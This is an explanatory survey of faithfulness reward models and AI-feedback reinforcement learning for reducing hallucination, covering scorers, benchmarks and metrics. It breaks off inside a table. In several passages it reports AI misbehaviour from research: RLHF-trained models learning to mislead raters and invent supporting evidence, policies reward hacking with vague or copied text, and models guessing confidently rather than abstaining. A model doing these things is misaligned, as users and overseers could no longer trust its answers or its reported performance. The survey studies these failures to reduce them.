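# Faithfulness reward models and AI-feedback reinforcement learning for reducing hallucination in language models

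## What faithfulness means and how language models learn from AI feedback

A faithfulness reward model is a machine-learning model that grades how well evidence supports a piece of text. The evidence can be a document supplied by a user or passages returned by a search engine. Developers use the grades to train a second model, the language model that writes the text, to make things up less often. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently whether or not evidence supports what they write, and readers usually can't spot a made-up date or quotation without checking the source. Paying people to check every training example would be expensive, so researchers use other models to do it.

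This method takes its definition of unsupported text from older research on automatic summarisation. It also borrows a technique from earlier work on training chatbots, using one model's judgement to change another's behaviour.

### Hallucination, faithfulness and factuality

Take an invented news item:

> The Eiffel Tower closed to visitors on Tuesday because of high winds. Its operator expects to reopen it on Thursday.

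Suppose a model has to summarise a passage reporting that strong winds closed the Eiffel Tower on Tuesday. The passage supports the summary "Strong winds shut the Eiffel Tower on Tuesday" and contradicts "Strong winds shut the Eiffel Tower on Thursday". A third summary, "The Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889, closed on Tuesday", is harder to classify because the year is correct but doesn't appear in the passage.

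A text is faithful when the supplied evidence supports everything in it, whether or not that evidence is true. A text is factual when it agrees with the facts, which in practice usually means that it agrees with sources someone has looked up. So the first summary is faithful, the second is not, and the third is factual but not faithful. If the newspaper had misprinted the day of the closure, a summary that repeated the misprint would be faithful but false. The term "hallucination" covers both content that the evidence does not support and content that is false.

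The strict reading, on which even "1889" counts as a hallucination, goes back to Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the source document, though they allowed paraphrases and fair inferences. They called an error intrinsic when it misrepresents material from the document (the wrong day) and extrinsic when it adds material from outside (the year). In one of their examples, which closely resembles the Eiffel Tower one, a model summarising a BBC article about a London mayoral candidate added that the election was in 2016, which was correct but not in the article. Maynez and colleagues would tolerate such additions because background knowledge can improve a summary. A reward that penalises every unsupported detail is therefore stricter than they wanted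 summarisers to be.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" has since changed. In machine translation, it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. The term was later used in summarisation, and it now loosely means any fluent falsehood. In the paper's example, a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when a user asks where Holmes lives, replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address. A summarisation researcher might mark that as a hallucination, while a researcher who works on general question answering might mark it as right. A claim to have cut hallucinations by 40% therefore means little until the reader knows whether the output was checked against a document, a set of search results, or facts about the world.

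Some researchers would exclude factuality from the definition of hallucination. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reserve "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the model's input or its training data. By this definition, a model whose training data ends in 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. They also use "extrinsic" for conflict with the training data, which differs from its meaning in some other papers. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keep the broad definition and divide hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness types.

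The distinction matters when building a grader. A grader can judge faithfulness using only the text and the evidence, both of which are available. To judge factuality, it needs an outside authority on what is true, and Bang and colleagues point out that such an authority can be hard to define and is sometimes disputed.

### Policies, rewards and reinforcement learning

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one. Billions of numerical weights determine those probabilities. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to imitate an enormous body of text as an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well.

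Reinforcement learning trains a model on text it generates itself, so it needs no example text to imitate. A grader gives each output a number, called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more probable. The model being trained is called the policy because it acts as a rule for choosing the next token in any situation. A reward model is a separate model that computes the reward.

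Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the Eiffel Tower item. Two give the right day and nothing extra, one gives Thursday, and one adds 1889. A faithfulness reward model compares each summary with the passage and gives the first two high scores. The update then makes summaries like those two slightly more probable, without anyone having to write an example summary for the policy to copy, and the process moves on to the next document. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for this, compares several answers to one prompt in this way.

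Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained summarisers this way, using a reward from an entailment classifier, which estimates whether one text follows from another. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, extended the idea to open-ended questions that have no accompanying document. Their system finds web pages relevant to the answer, and a language model checks them for contradictions with the answer.

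### From human preferences to AI feedback

Before models graded responses in place of fact-checkers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned raw language models into usable assistants. In RLHF, people read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict those preferences, and the policy then trains against the reward model. The grader is still a model, but it has learned from human judgements, typically tens of thousands of them.

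In December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced part of that human labour in *Constitutional AI*. The Anthropic researchers wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why, so they wrote roughly ten principles in plain English. A language model first criticised and rewrote its own responses using the principles, and the researchers trained it on the rewrites. Next, a model compared pairs of responses and picked the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, while people still labelled helpfulness, and the researchers trained a reward model on both sets of labels. They called this second stage reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. They used it to reduce harm and did not address whether answers were grounded in evidence.

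*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) directly compared AI labels with human ones, which the earlier work had not done, on summarisation and two kinds of dialogue. An off-the-shelf language model judged each pair of responses twice, in opposite orders, because such models tend to favour one position over the other. For summaries and helpful dialogue, human raters liked policies trained on AI labels about as much as those trained on human labels. The researchers estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

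A second idea in the same paper is closer to later methods. A reward model is trained on text the policy wrote early on, and as the policy changes, its new text resembles that training data less and less. Lee and colleagues did without a separate reward model. During training, they had a language model rate each response from 1 to 10 and used the rescaled rating as the reward.

Many faithfulness rewards keep this arrangement but use a narrower question. In the 2023 work, the labelling model chose the better of two summaries overall, weighing coherence, coverage and accuracy together. A faithfulness scorer judges only whether the given evidence supports the text. A third party can usually verify that judgement by reading the passage, whereas choosing the better summary is often a matter of taste.

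### Why ordinary training leaves fabrication in place

Preference training has made assistants much more useful and somewhat less prone to inventing things. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, credit it with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But each stage of ordinary training leaves some pressure to fabricate.

Hallucination starts in pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out if it has not seen them often enough. Kalai and colleagues prove, for an idealised setting, that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Summarisers also imitate examples that are themselves unfaithful. In the BBC dataset that Maynez and colleagues studied, the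 "summary" of each article is its opening sentence, written by a journalist. This sentence often contains true details that the rest of the article lacks, so a model that imitates such sentences well learns to add details that its source text lacks.

Preference training then rewards what looks good to a rater. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a human rater approves of it, and whether the reward model predicts approval. Training optimizes the predicted approval. Raters are short of time, overlook subtle errors, and tend to approve of answers that are assertive, flattering or long. In the paper's experiment, people had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of several thousand words. Preference training made the answers more convincing but hardly more correct. The models also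 learned to invent supporting evidence, a clear failure of faithfulness, even though both they and the raters had the source text.

Those models were small by present standards, but the bias persists in newer ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, most of them near the top of the current rankings. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it followed an admission of doubt. Training on such scores pushes a policy to give the same wrong answers without admitting doubt.

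For questions with a known answer, developers can bypass raters and reward correctness directly. This removes the premium on charm, but it creates another problem, which Kalai and colleagues explain by analogy with a school exam. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model has a best guess with a 30% chance of being right. Its expected scores are:

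Guess: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 points. "I don't know": 0 points.

When only correct answers earn credit, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure, even if each guess has only a 1% chance of being right. This argument was originally about benchmarks, the public tests developers use to compare models. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstention (declining to answer) and one gave only partial credit. Developers choose models and training methods by these scores, so the benchmarks indirectly encourage training models to guess. When accuracy is itself the training reward, it encourages guessing directly.

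Penalizing errors reverses the result. If a wrong answer loses a point, the 30% guess is worth −0.4 and abstaining is better. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) recommend stating the penalty in the question itself. With a three-point penalty, for instance, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

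Penalties of this kind work well for questions with an answer key, but there is no key for a two-page answer about a medical condition. An accuracy reward also doesn't depend on where an answer came from, so a model that ignores the supplied document and answers from memory gets the full reward whenever its memory is right.

### The bet behind the method

A faithfulness reward is an attempt to fill that gap. It assumes that checking a text against evidence is easier than writing a faithful text, and the Eiffel Tower item gives some support for this. A model writing the summary has to decide what matters, compress it, and rephrase it while keeping every detail correct, whereas a scorer checking the day given in the summary only has to find one sentence in the source and compare two words.

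Some theory also supports the assumption that checking text is easier than writing it. Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's rate of producing errors is at least roughly twice its error rate at telling valid text from invalid, so writing is the harder task in this sense. This support is limited because the theorem concerns a model that judges from its training alone, without evidence to consult, and it sets no upper limit on checking errors. The assumption is also more plausible for some texts than for others. Verifying a claim that draws on several scattered paragraphs takes careful reading, and a scorer has to read all of a long report to establish that it never mentions a fact.

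The method can fail at two points, one of which is the scorer. It may accept "The tower reopens on Thursday" when the operator only expects it to, or reject a fair paraphrase because the wording is unfamiliar. If a newspaper uses the scorer to screen a single article, such a mistake affects only that article, but if the scorer supplies a reward, the mistake recurs whenever the pattern does, and each recurrence makes the pattern more common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, raises the same concern about AI feedback in general, including how closely the AI's judgement tracks the human judgement it replaces and how its bias affects the model that learns from it.

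The policy can also exploit the reward even when every verdict is correct. The summary "The Eiffel Tower closed" is faithful but tells the reader very little, and a passage copied word for word is faithful too. Roit and colleagues named both outcomes as risks of a reward based on entailment alone. They called this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what it was meant to measure. Bai and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with harmlessness, where an assistant that answers "I don't know" to everything is completely safe but useless. Scoring errors and exploitation also compound each other, because the policy produces a vast number of texts during training and the update reinforces whichever ones score well. Training therefore has a good chance of finding an error that the scorer makes on only one summary in a thousand.

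## How a model scores whether a text is supported by its evidence

Given a text and its evidence, some faithfulness scorers return one number for the whole text, some return a verdict on each claim, and others list the words that lack support. An editor might prefer the list, but a policy in training receives only a number, so that number has to distinguish a slightly better answer from a slightly worse one. The price of each judgement also matters, because a training run can need hundreds of thousands of them.

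### One verdict for the whole text

The oldest design comes from natural language inference, a task in which a classifier receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. To score a summary's faithfulness, developers use the source document as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. They usually merge the last two outcomes, since a detail missing from the document counts against a summary just as a contradiction does.

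In *TRUE*, Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) built a widely used scorer of this kind. They trained the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google language model, on public collections of labelled text pairs to output "1" for entailment and "0" otherwise. The score is the probability the model assigns to "1". Each check takes one pass through the model and one token of output, which is little computation compared with the methods below.

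Entailment classifiers handle long documents poorly because most of their training pairs are short and some classifiers can't take in much text. The entailment model in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) accepts 512 tokens, which leaves room for 400 words of source. If a summary correctly reports something from the part that didn't fit, the classifier can't confirm it.

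*AlignScore* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) splits the document into chunks and the text into sentences. Its model scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps each sentence's highest score, and averages those scores. The model is small, at 355 million parameters. If a sentence draws on two distant parts of the document, there may be no single chunk that fully supports it.

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) targets that problem with a family of small checkers, the largest of which, Bespoke-MiniCheck, has 7 billion parameters. The researchers used a large language model to generate training documents in which a claim's support is spread over several sentences, along with versions that lack one of the necessary pieces. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several checkers on a large collection of labelled claims. It used balanced accuracy, which averages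 the accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims, so random guessing scores 50%. Bespoke-MiniCheck scored 77.4%, compared with 75.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger general model, and 70.4% for AlignScore.

Small checkers still make some basic mistakes. When Rao and colleagues tested MiniCheck on claims that required school arithmetic, it got 51.3% right, where guessing would get 50%. They also trained their own checker, and its most common error on the general claims was accepting a claim because it reused the document's phrases. Such a checker might wrongly accept "The Eiffel Tower closed to visitors on Thursday" because only one word is wrong.

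### Splitting an answer into claims

Suppose a model has the news item about the Eiffel Tower, which closed on Tuesday because of high winds and which its operator expects to reopen on Thursday. Asked what happened, the model gives this two-sentence answer:

> High winds closed the Eiffel Tower to visitors on Tuesday. The tower, which opened in 1889, should reopen on Friday.

A good whole-text classifier returns a score near 0, because the passage does not entail the answer as a whole. A claim-level scorer first breaks the answer into pieces and checks each one:

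| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower closed to visitors on Tuesday | Supported |
| High winds caused the closure | Supported |
| The tower opened in 1889 | Unsupported (the passage gives no year) |
| The tower should reopen on Friday | Contradicted (the passage gives Thursday) |

Two of the four claims pass, so the claim-level score is 0.5. Both scorers are correct. If the policy's next attempt corrects Friday to Thursday but leaves the year unchanged, the whole-text score stays near 0, while the claim-level score rises to 0.75. An algorithm such as GRPO, which reinforces the better answers in a group, can learn from this difference in claim-level scores but gets almost nothing from the whole-text scores.

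The fraction also depends on how many claims the answer makes. If the original answer added that the tower has an operator, which the passage supports, its score would rise from 2/4 to 3/5 even though both errors remain.

Splitting claims into parts does little to improve accuracy. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to split the claims in 12 test sets, and accepted a claim only if every part passed. Across the ten scorers they tried, no scorer's average score changed by more than half a point. Most of those claims were already short, so the result is weak evidence about page-long answers. When the scorer is used as a reward, the main benefit of splitting is probably that it gives a graded score.

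The best-known claim-level pipelines check facts about the world, so they must search for evidence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits model-written biographies into short facts and reports the percentage that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, from *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024), uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. A language model rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, drops facts irrelevant to the question, and runs several searches for each remaining fact before judging whether the results support it.

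Both pipelines can trip over sentences that nobody could check, such as advice or opinion. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) designed *VeriScore* to skip them. It works in four steps:

1. An extractor goes through the answer sentence by sentence, with the neighbouring sentences as context, and writes out only the verifiable claims. Each claim has to stand alone, so "it" becomes "the Eiffel Tower".
2. The system sends each claim to a search engine as a query and keeps the snippets that come back.
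3. A verifier model decides whether the snippets support the claim.
4. A formula combines the share of claims that pass with the number that pass.

The last step stops a very short answer from getting a perfect score. Let S be the number of supported claims, C the number of claims extracted, and K a target, usually the median number of claims in answers to that kind of question. Then:

precision P = S / C

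recall R = the smaller of S / K and 1

score = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

With K = 4, this procedure gives the Eiffel Tower answer a score of 0.75. Web pages confirm the year 1889, so three of its four claims pass, and P and R are both 0.75. The earlier check found two errors in the same claims, but this one finds only one because searching the web tests factuality rather than faithfulness. The reply "The Eiffel Tower closed on Tuesday" has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.25, so it scores 0.4.

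A scorer that relies only on the evidence it is given can be wrong when that evidence is incomplete. In *MedRAGChecker*, a medical pipeline by Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), the text checker assigned 93% confidence to the claim "Aspirin is safe for children with viral infections" because the retrieved passages did not mention Reye's syndrome, a dangerous condition linked to aspirin in children. *MedRAGChecker* adds a database of medical relationships to catch such errors, but a database with poor coverage made the results worse by producing false contradictions on claims it didn't cover.

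Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. When Ji and colleagues inspected 50 sets of extracted claims, 12 split one fact into redundant claims, 8 merged several facts into one, and 3 contained a claim that the answer never made. They consider the redundant claims harmless for evaluation, but in a reward that averages over claims, counting a supported fact twice would reduce the penalty for any error in the same answer.

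Each claim also needs its own check. In Ji and colleagues' system, a check costs about $0.02 with GPT-4.1, a large OpenAI model, and $0.0004 with a group of small models trained to imitate it. If a training run scored 100,000 answers with five claims each, the checks alone would cost $10,000 with the large model and $200 with the small ones.

### Language models as judges

The quickest way to get a scorer is to prompt a general language model with the evidence, the text and a description of what counts as unsupported. The model then outputs a verdict, often after some reasoning. This method needs no training data, and changing the standard only requires editing the prompt.

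Judges of this kind tend to flag too many texts as hallucinated. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which people marked the hallucinations. When GPT-4o gave only a verdict, it flagged on average 90.9% of the texts that contained hallucinations (its recall), but only 53.6% of the texts it flagged contained any (its precision). Having it reason before giving the verdict raised precision to 68.3% but lowered recall to 83.1%. A policy trained on such verdicts would regularly lose reward for faithful answers, and saying less may be the safest way to avoid that.

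Newer judges are better. On Si and colleagues' 12 test sets, GPT-5.2 had an average macro-F1 of 86.1, compared with 76.1 for GPT-4o. Macro-F1 averages performance on the supported and unsupported classes. Price is still a problem, since 1,200 checks cost $15.30 with GPT-5.2 and about $0.10 with the researchers' own 8-billion-parameter checker, which did just as well.

Two judges can also give different rewards for the same text. Ji and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o the same pairs of claims and evidence. The two models agreed on 96.2% of the labels for questions taken from research abstracts, but on only 32.1% for health questions that people posted on Reddit.

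### Marking the unsupported words

A span detector takes the same input as the other scorers and returns the exact stretches of text that lack support. Some detectors are small classifiers that label every token in a single pass. Others are language models that list the unsupported phrases, sometimes after reasoning through the text. The median hallucinated span in RAGTruth is only five tokens long, according to *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*.

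Researchers grade these detectors with span-F1, which compares the characters the detector marked with those a human annotator marked. Precision is the share of the detector's marked characters that the annotator also marked, and recall is the share of the annotator's marked characters that the detector also marked. Span-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, the same formula as in VeriScore's last step.

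Span-F1 weights errors by their length, regardless of how serious they are. In the Eiffel Tower answer, an annotator would mark "which opened in 1889" (20 characters) and "Friday" (6 characters). A detector that finds only the first phrase has a precision of 1 and a recall of 20/26, for a span-F1 of 0.87. A detector that finds only "Friday" gets 0.38, even though that is the error that could make a visitor come a day later than necessary.

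General models do poorly on this task. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 found 71% of the hallucinated characters, but only 30% of the characters it marked were hallucinated. Specialised training helps a great deal, and much of it has recently used reinforcement learning.

### Training the scorer itself by reinforcement learning

A scorer can itself be trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several judgements of the same text, a program compares each with a label from people or a stronger model, and training makes the matching judgements more likely. Because the reward comes from these labels, this stage doesn't need another faithfulness scorer.

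A team at Huawei trained one this way. HA-GRM, the Hallucination-Aware Generative Reward Model of Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, started as Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. It has to say whether a response contains any hallucination and then list the hallucinated spans. Its reward is:

- 0 if the output breaks the required format
- 1 if the format is valid but the overall label is wrong
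- 1 + span-F1 if the format is valid and the label is right

For the Eiffel Tower answer, a judgement that catches only the year would score 1.87, one that catches only "Friday" would score 1.38, and one that declares the whole answer clean would score 1. The span term gives different scores to judgements that all have the right label, much as claim-level scoring gives different scores to imperfect answers. HA-GRM also learned to compare pieces of creative writing, using a separate reward.

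The researchers trained it on RAGTruth's summaries and question-answering texts and held back a third task, data-to-text, in which a model describes a structured record such as a restaurant listing. They compared it with Qwen3-4B without this training and with a version trained to imitate labelled examples (supervised training). The response columns below show F1 for the overall label, and the last column shows span-F1 over all three tasks.

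| Version | All tasks | Summaries | Questions | Data-to-text (held out) | Spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 74.58 | 65.76 | 54.67 | 85.41 | 37.33 |
| Supervised training | 66.37 | 66.10 | 70.48 | 65.09 | 44.58 |
| HA-GRM | 78.08 | 69.47 | 67.75 | 83.94 | 50.38 |

Most of HA-GRM's lead of almost 12 points over supervised training comes from the task that neither version trained on. The supervised version's score fell 20 points on that task, while HA-GRM's fell 1.5. On question answering, the supervised version scored higher. The result is therefore stronger evidence that reinforcement learning preserves a model's existing abilities than that it teaches detection better.

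*SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this reading. For a model of the same size trained on all three tasks, response-level F1 was 84.7 with ordinary supervised training, 84.0 with plain GRPO, and 84.8 with the paper's more elaborate method.

The F1 score also hides a drop in recall, which matters for a reward model. When HA-GRM flags a response, it is right about 86% of the time, but its recall is 71.6%, compared with 80.7% for the untrained model. It therefore misses more than a quarter of the hallucinated responses in the test.

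As intended, the span term in the reward raised span-F1 by nearly six points, from 44.43 for a version rewarded only for the response label. It raised response-level F1 by only 0.7 points, a gap that a second training run might well erase.

*FaithLens* rewards useful explanations as well as correct verdicts. Si and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on verdicts and explanations written by a larger model, after filtering out examples with wrong labels or unhelpful explanations. They then applied GRPO, giving each output up to three points: one for the right verdict, one for the right format, and one if the explanation led an untrained model to the right verdict. The untrained model performs poorly on its own, averaging 56.3 on the 12 test sets.

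FaithLens averaged 86.4, but only 82.6 without the reinforcement learning stage. Without the explanation point it still reached 85.7, so most of the improvement in detection came from elsewhere. The point mainly improved the explanations, as graded by GPT-4.1. However, an explanation could earn the point without citing any evidence, because simply stating the correct verdict could lead the untrained model to the same verdict.

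Su and colleagues, mostly at Apple, use span-F1 as the whole reward. Their detector reasons through the text before listing hallucinated spans, and it earns the span-F1 of its list, or 1 if it correctly returns an empty list. When trained with plain GRPO, the detector drifted towards reporting no hallucinations. An invented example shows why.

Suppose the detector makes four attempts at a faithful text. One returns an empty list and earns 1, and three flag something and earn 0. In four attempts at a hallucinated text, one returns an empty list and earns 0, one partly matches the hallucinated words and earns 0.4, and two flag the wrong words and earn 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the advantage, which sets the direction and size of the update. In both groups, the best attempt gets an advantage of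 +1.73 and the others get −0.58. Across the two texts, the average advantage is +0.58 for returning an empty list and −0.19 for flagging something. Because returning an empty list is easier than finding the hallucinated words, training pushes the detector towards returning empty lists.

Su and colleagues halved the advantages on faithful texts after dividing by the spread of the rewards. Lowering the reward for a correct empty list doesn't help, because the division cancels the change. With a 7-billion-parameter model, recall rose from 47.3% to 51.2% and span-F1 from 54.2 to 55.9. Supervised training had reached a span-F1 of 50.1.

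Hard examples cause another problem, because when every attempt in a group earns 0, there is no best attempt to reinforce. Dong and colleagues had a larger model respond to failed attempts with hints and questions, and instructed it not to reveal the answer. The detector gets this help only during training. It reached a span-F1 of 63.3, compared with 60.2 for plain GRPO and 58.7 for supervised training. LettuceDetect, a small token classifier that doesn't reason, scored 58.9 on the same test, so the extra accuracy requires a good deal of computing.

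### When reinforcement learning does not help

GRPO did not consistently improve the medical checkers in *MedRAGChecker*. Ji and colleagues started with four models that had already learned by supervised training to label claims as entailed, neutral or contradicted. They then trained the models with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for matching GPT-4.1's label and 0 otherwise. Some checkers became almost unusable. One built on a Qwen2 model marked 20.7% of claims as contradicted by the evidence before GRPO and 76.0% after. The researchers kept the supervised versions.

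Rao and colleagues had similarly disappointing results with a 1-billion-parameter checker. Supervised training on written reasoning brought it to a balanced accuracy of 78.1. A version trained with GRPO after the supervised stage reached only 74.2, and it had become more likely to label a claim as supported when the claim reused the document's wording.

Ji and colleagues don't name a cause, so any explanation is an inference from how the experiments differ. The most suggestive difference is how much the models could reason. During GRPO, Ji and colleagues' checkers could write at most three tokens, which is only enough for a label. Updating such a model can do little except make one label more likely and another less likely, which fits the jump in contradictions. Su and colleagues found that reasoning barely helped an untrained model on a single attempt, but that the best of many attempts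 improved much more with reasoning than without. Reinforcement learning can make those good attempts more common, provided the model is able to write them.

Reasoning can't be the full explanation, because the checker that Rao and colleagues trained wrote out its reasoning. It was also much smaller than the others, used compressed weights, and had only 400 training steps. Rao's team says that a longer run or a different reward might change the result.

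The quality of the training labels may also matter. HA-GRM learned from human annotations, whereas the medical checkers learned from GPT-4.1's labels, including labels for some kinds of question on which GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o often disagreed. If the labels are partly noise, a reward based on them also reinforces that noise.

A crude reward is a less convincing explanation. The version of HA-GRM that was rewarded only for format and the overall label still beat the untrained model by almost three points. Yang and colleagues also used a simple right-or-wrong reward, training their detector on hallucinations that a second model generated. When the second model stayed fixed, the first round of training raised the detector's average from 82.5 to 83.3, but another round lowered it to 73.6. When they also trained the second model to generate hallucinations that were harder to detect, the detector reached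 84.4 after two rounds. The reward rule was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the supply of examples.

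## How faithfulness scorers are validated

Researchers check a scorer by comparing its outputs with human judgments of the same texts. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) calls this the gold standard for evaluating faithfulness but notes that it is slow. The comparison usually produces a single figure, such as an F1 of 78, which depends heavily on what people labelled and how the researchers counted matches.

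### What people label

Human labels come at three levels of detail. A response label gives one verdict on a whole summary or answer, a sentence or claim label covers a single statement, and a span label marks the exact words that lack support. Researchers can turn fine labels into coarse ones, usually by counting an answer as hallucinated if it contains any marked span, but not the reverse, because a verdict on a whole answer doesn't show which words lack support.

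The labellers may be paid annotators, subject experts or the researchers themselves, and the instructions they follow affect the result. Malin and colleagues had people grade answers from 1 to 5 and counted the midpoint, 3, or higher as faithful. Raters could skip answers they were unsure about, and the analysis excluded these, so the test left out the most doubtful cases.

### Turning matches into a score

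Suppose annotators find hallucinations in 20 of 100 summaries. A scorer flags 22 summaries, made up of 14 hallucinated ones and 8 of the 80 faithful ones. The usual measures come out like this:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that match the human label | 86/100 = 0.86 |
| Precision (P) | Share of flagged texts that are hallucinated | 14/22 = 0.64 |
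| Recall (R) | Share of hallucinated texts that the scorer flags | 14/20 = 0.70 |
| False-alarm rate | Share of faithful texts that the scorer flags | 8/80 = 0.10 |
| F1 | 2PR / (P + R) | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and the share of faithful texts passed | (0.70 + 0.90)/2 = 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what luck would produce | 0.58 |

Kappa corrects agreement for chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. If the scorer flagged a random 22% of the summaries and the annotators a random 20%, both would flag the same 4.4% and pass the same 62.4%, so they would agree on 66.8% by chance. They actually agree on 86%. Kappa divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess, which gives (0.86 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) = 0.58. For comparison, *TPA* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.64 and an accuracy of 0.82 for Claude Opus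 4.6 judging 450 responses from RAGTruth.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a scorer when hallucinations are rare. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of risk prediction, an LLM judge labeled all 105 responses faithful. This matched the researchers' own labels on 102 responses (97%) but missed all three inaccurate ones, so the judge's recall for inaccuracies was 0, its balanced accuracy 0.5 and its kappa 0.

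Balanced accuracy reveals that kind of failure, but scorers with similar balanced accuracy can still make different errors, which matters for training. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested a commercial system that puts each claim to two or three other models and combines their answers. On a sample of 2,992 claims, its balanced accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 78.7% for one of those models alone. The combined system passed 82.5% of supported claims and caught 77.5% of unsupported ones, while the single model passed 89.5% and caught 67.8%. Used as a reward, the single model would leave about a third of unsupported claims unpenalised, while the combined system would penalise more than a sixth of supported ones.

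### The main test sets

Much of the research on hallucination detectors relies on RAGTruth. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) describes it as a set of answers to questions, news summaries and descriptions of structured records that six language models wrote from supplied material. Annotators marked the hallucinated spans and sorted them into four types, which *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists as evident conflicts with the document, subtle conflicts, evident unsupported additions and subtle unsupported additions.

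The best of the leading systems that Hobbs and Hinson list classifies individual claims in RAGTruth with a balanced accuracy of 90.5%. The trained detector described in *TPA* judges whether a whole response contains a hallucination, and it reached an F1 of 0.87 on responses from Mistral-7B. The two measures aren't directly comparable.

LLM-AggreFact pools 11 labelled datasets into 29,320 test claims. Its public leaderboard averages the balanced accuracy on each dataset, so RAGTruth, which supplies more than half of the claims, has the same weight as a dataset with 358. On 15 November 2026 the best average on the leaderboard was 79.45, from nimble-v4-max, a 27-billion-parameter model from Bespoke Labs. Hobbs and Hinson followed the same procedure and measured 79.51 for GauntletScore. They sell the system, but they froze it before the test and released its verdict on every claim, so anyone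 can check the figure. Their 95% confidence interval, 78.47 to 80.53, includes nimble-v4-max's score, so the two systems are tied.

Scores on LLM-AggreFact have risen slowly. An older version of its leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, ranked Bespoke-MiniCheck first. Rao and colleagues measured that 2024 checker at 77.4, about two points below today's leaders. On ExpertQA, one of the benchmark's 11 datasets, the six leading published systems all score between 59.0 and 60.6, not far above guessing.

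*FaithBench* (2024) uses 75 articles whose summaries existing detectors often disagreed about. People marked the hallucinated spans in ten summaries of each article, and detectors were only about 50% accurate. By May 2025, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) had reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% and a macro-F1 of 82.1 by prompting OpenAI's o3-mini-high as a judge. Because the set holds only difficult cases, a scorer's rank on it may not match its rank on ordinary summaries.

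Google's FACTS Grounding tests models that write responses, not the scorers that check them. Each request comes with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, decide whether the response is grounded, meaning that the supplied material supports every claim that needs support. They also disqualify responses too vague to answer the request. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reported in December 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top score, 74.2%.

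A benchmark of this kind is only as good as its judges, so Cheng and colleagues compared several candidates against human ratings of 320 responses, trying most of them with both an old and a new prompt. Their published rates imply these counts:

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
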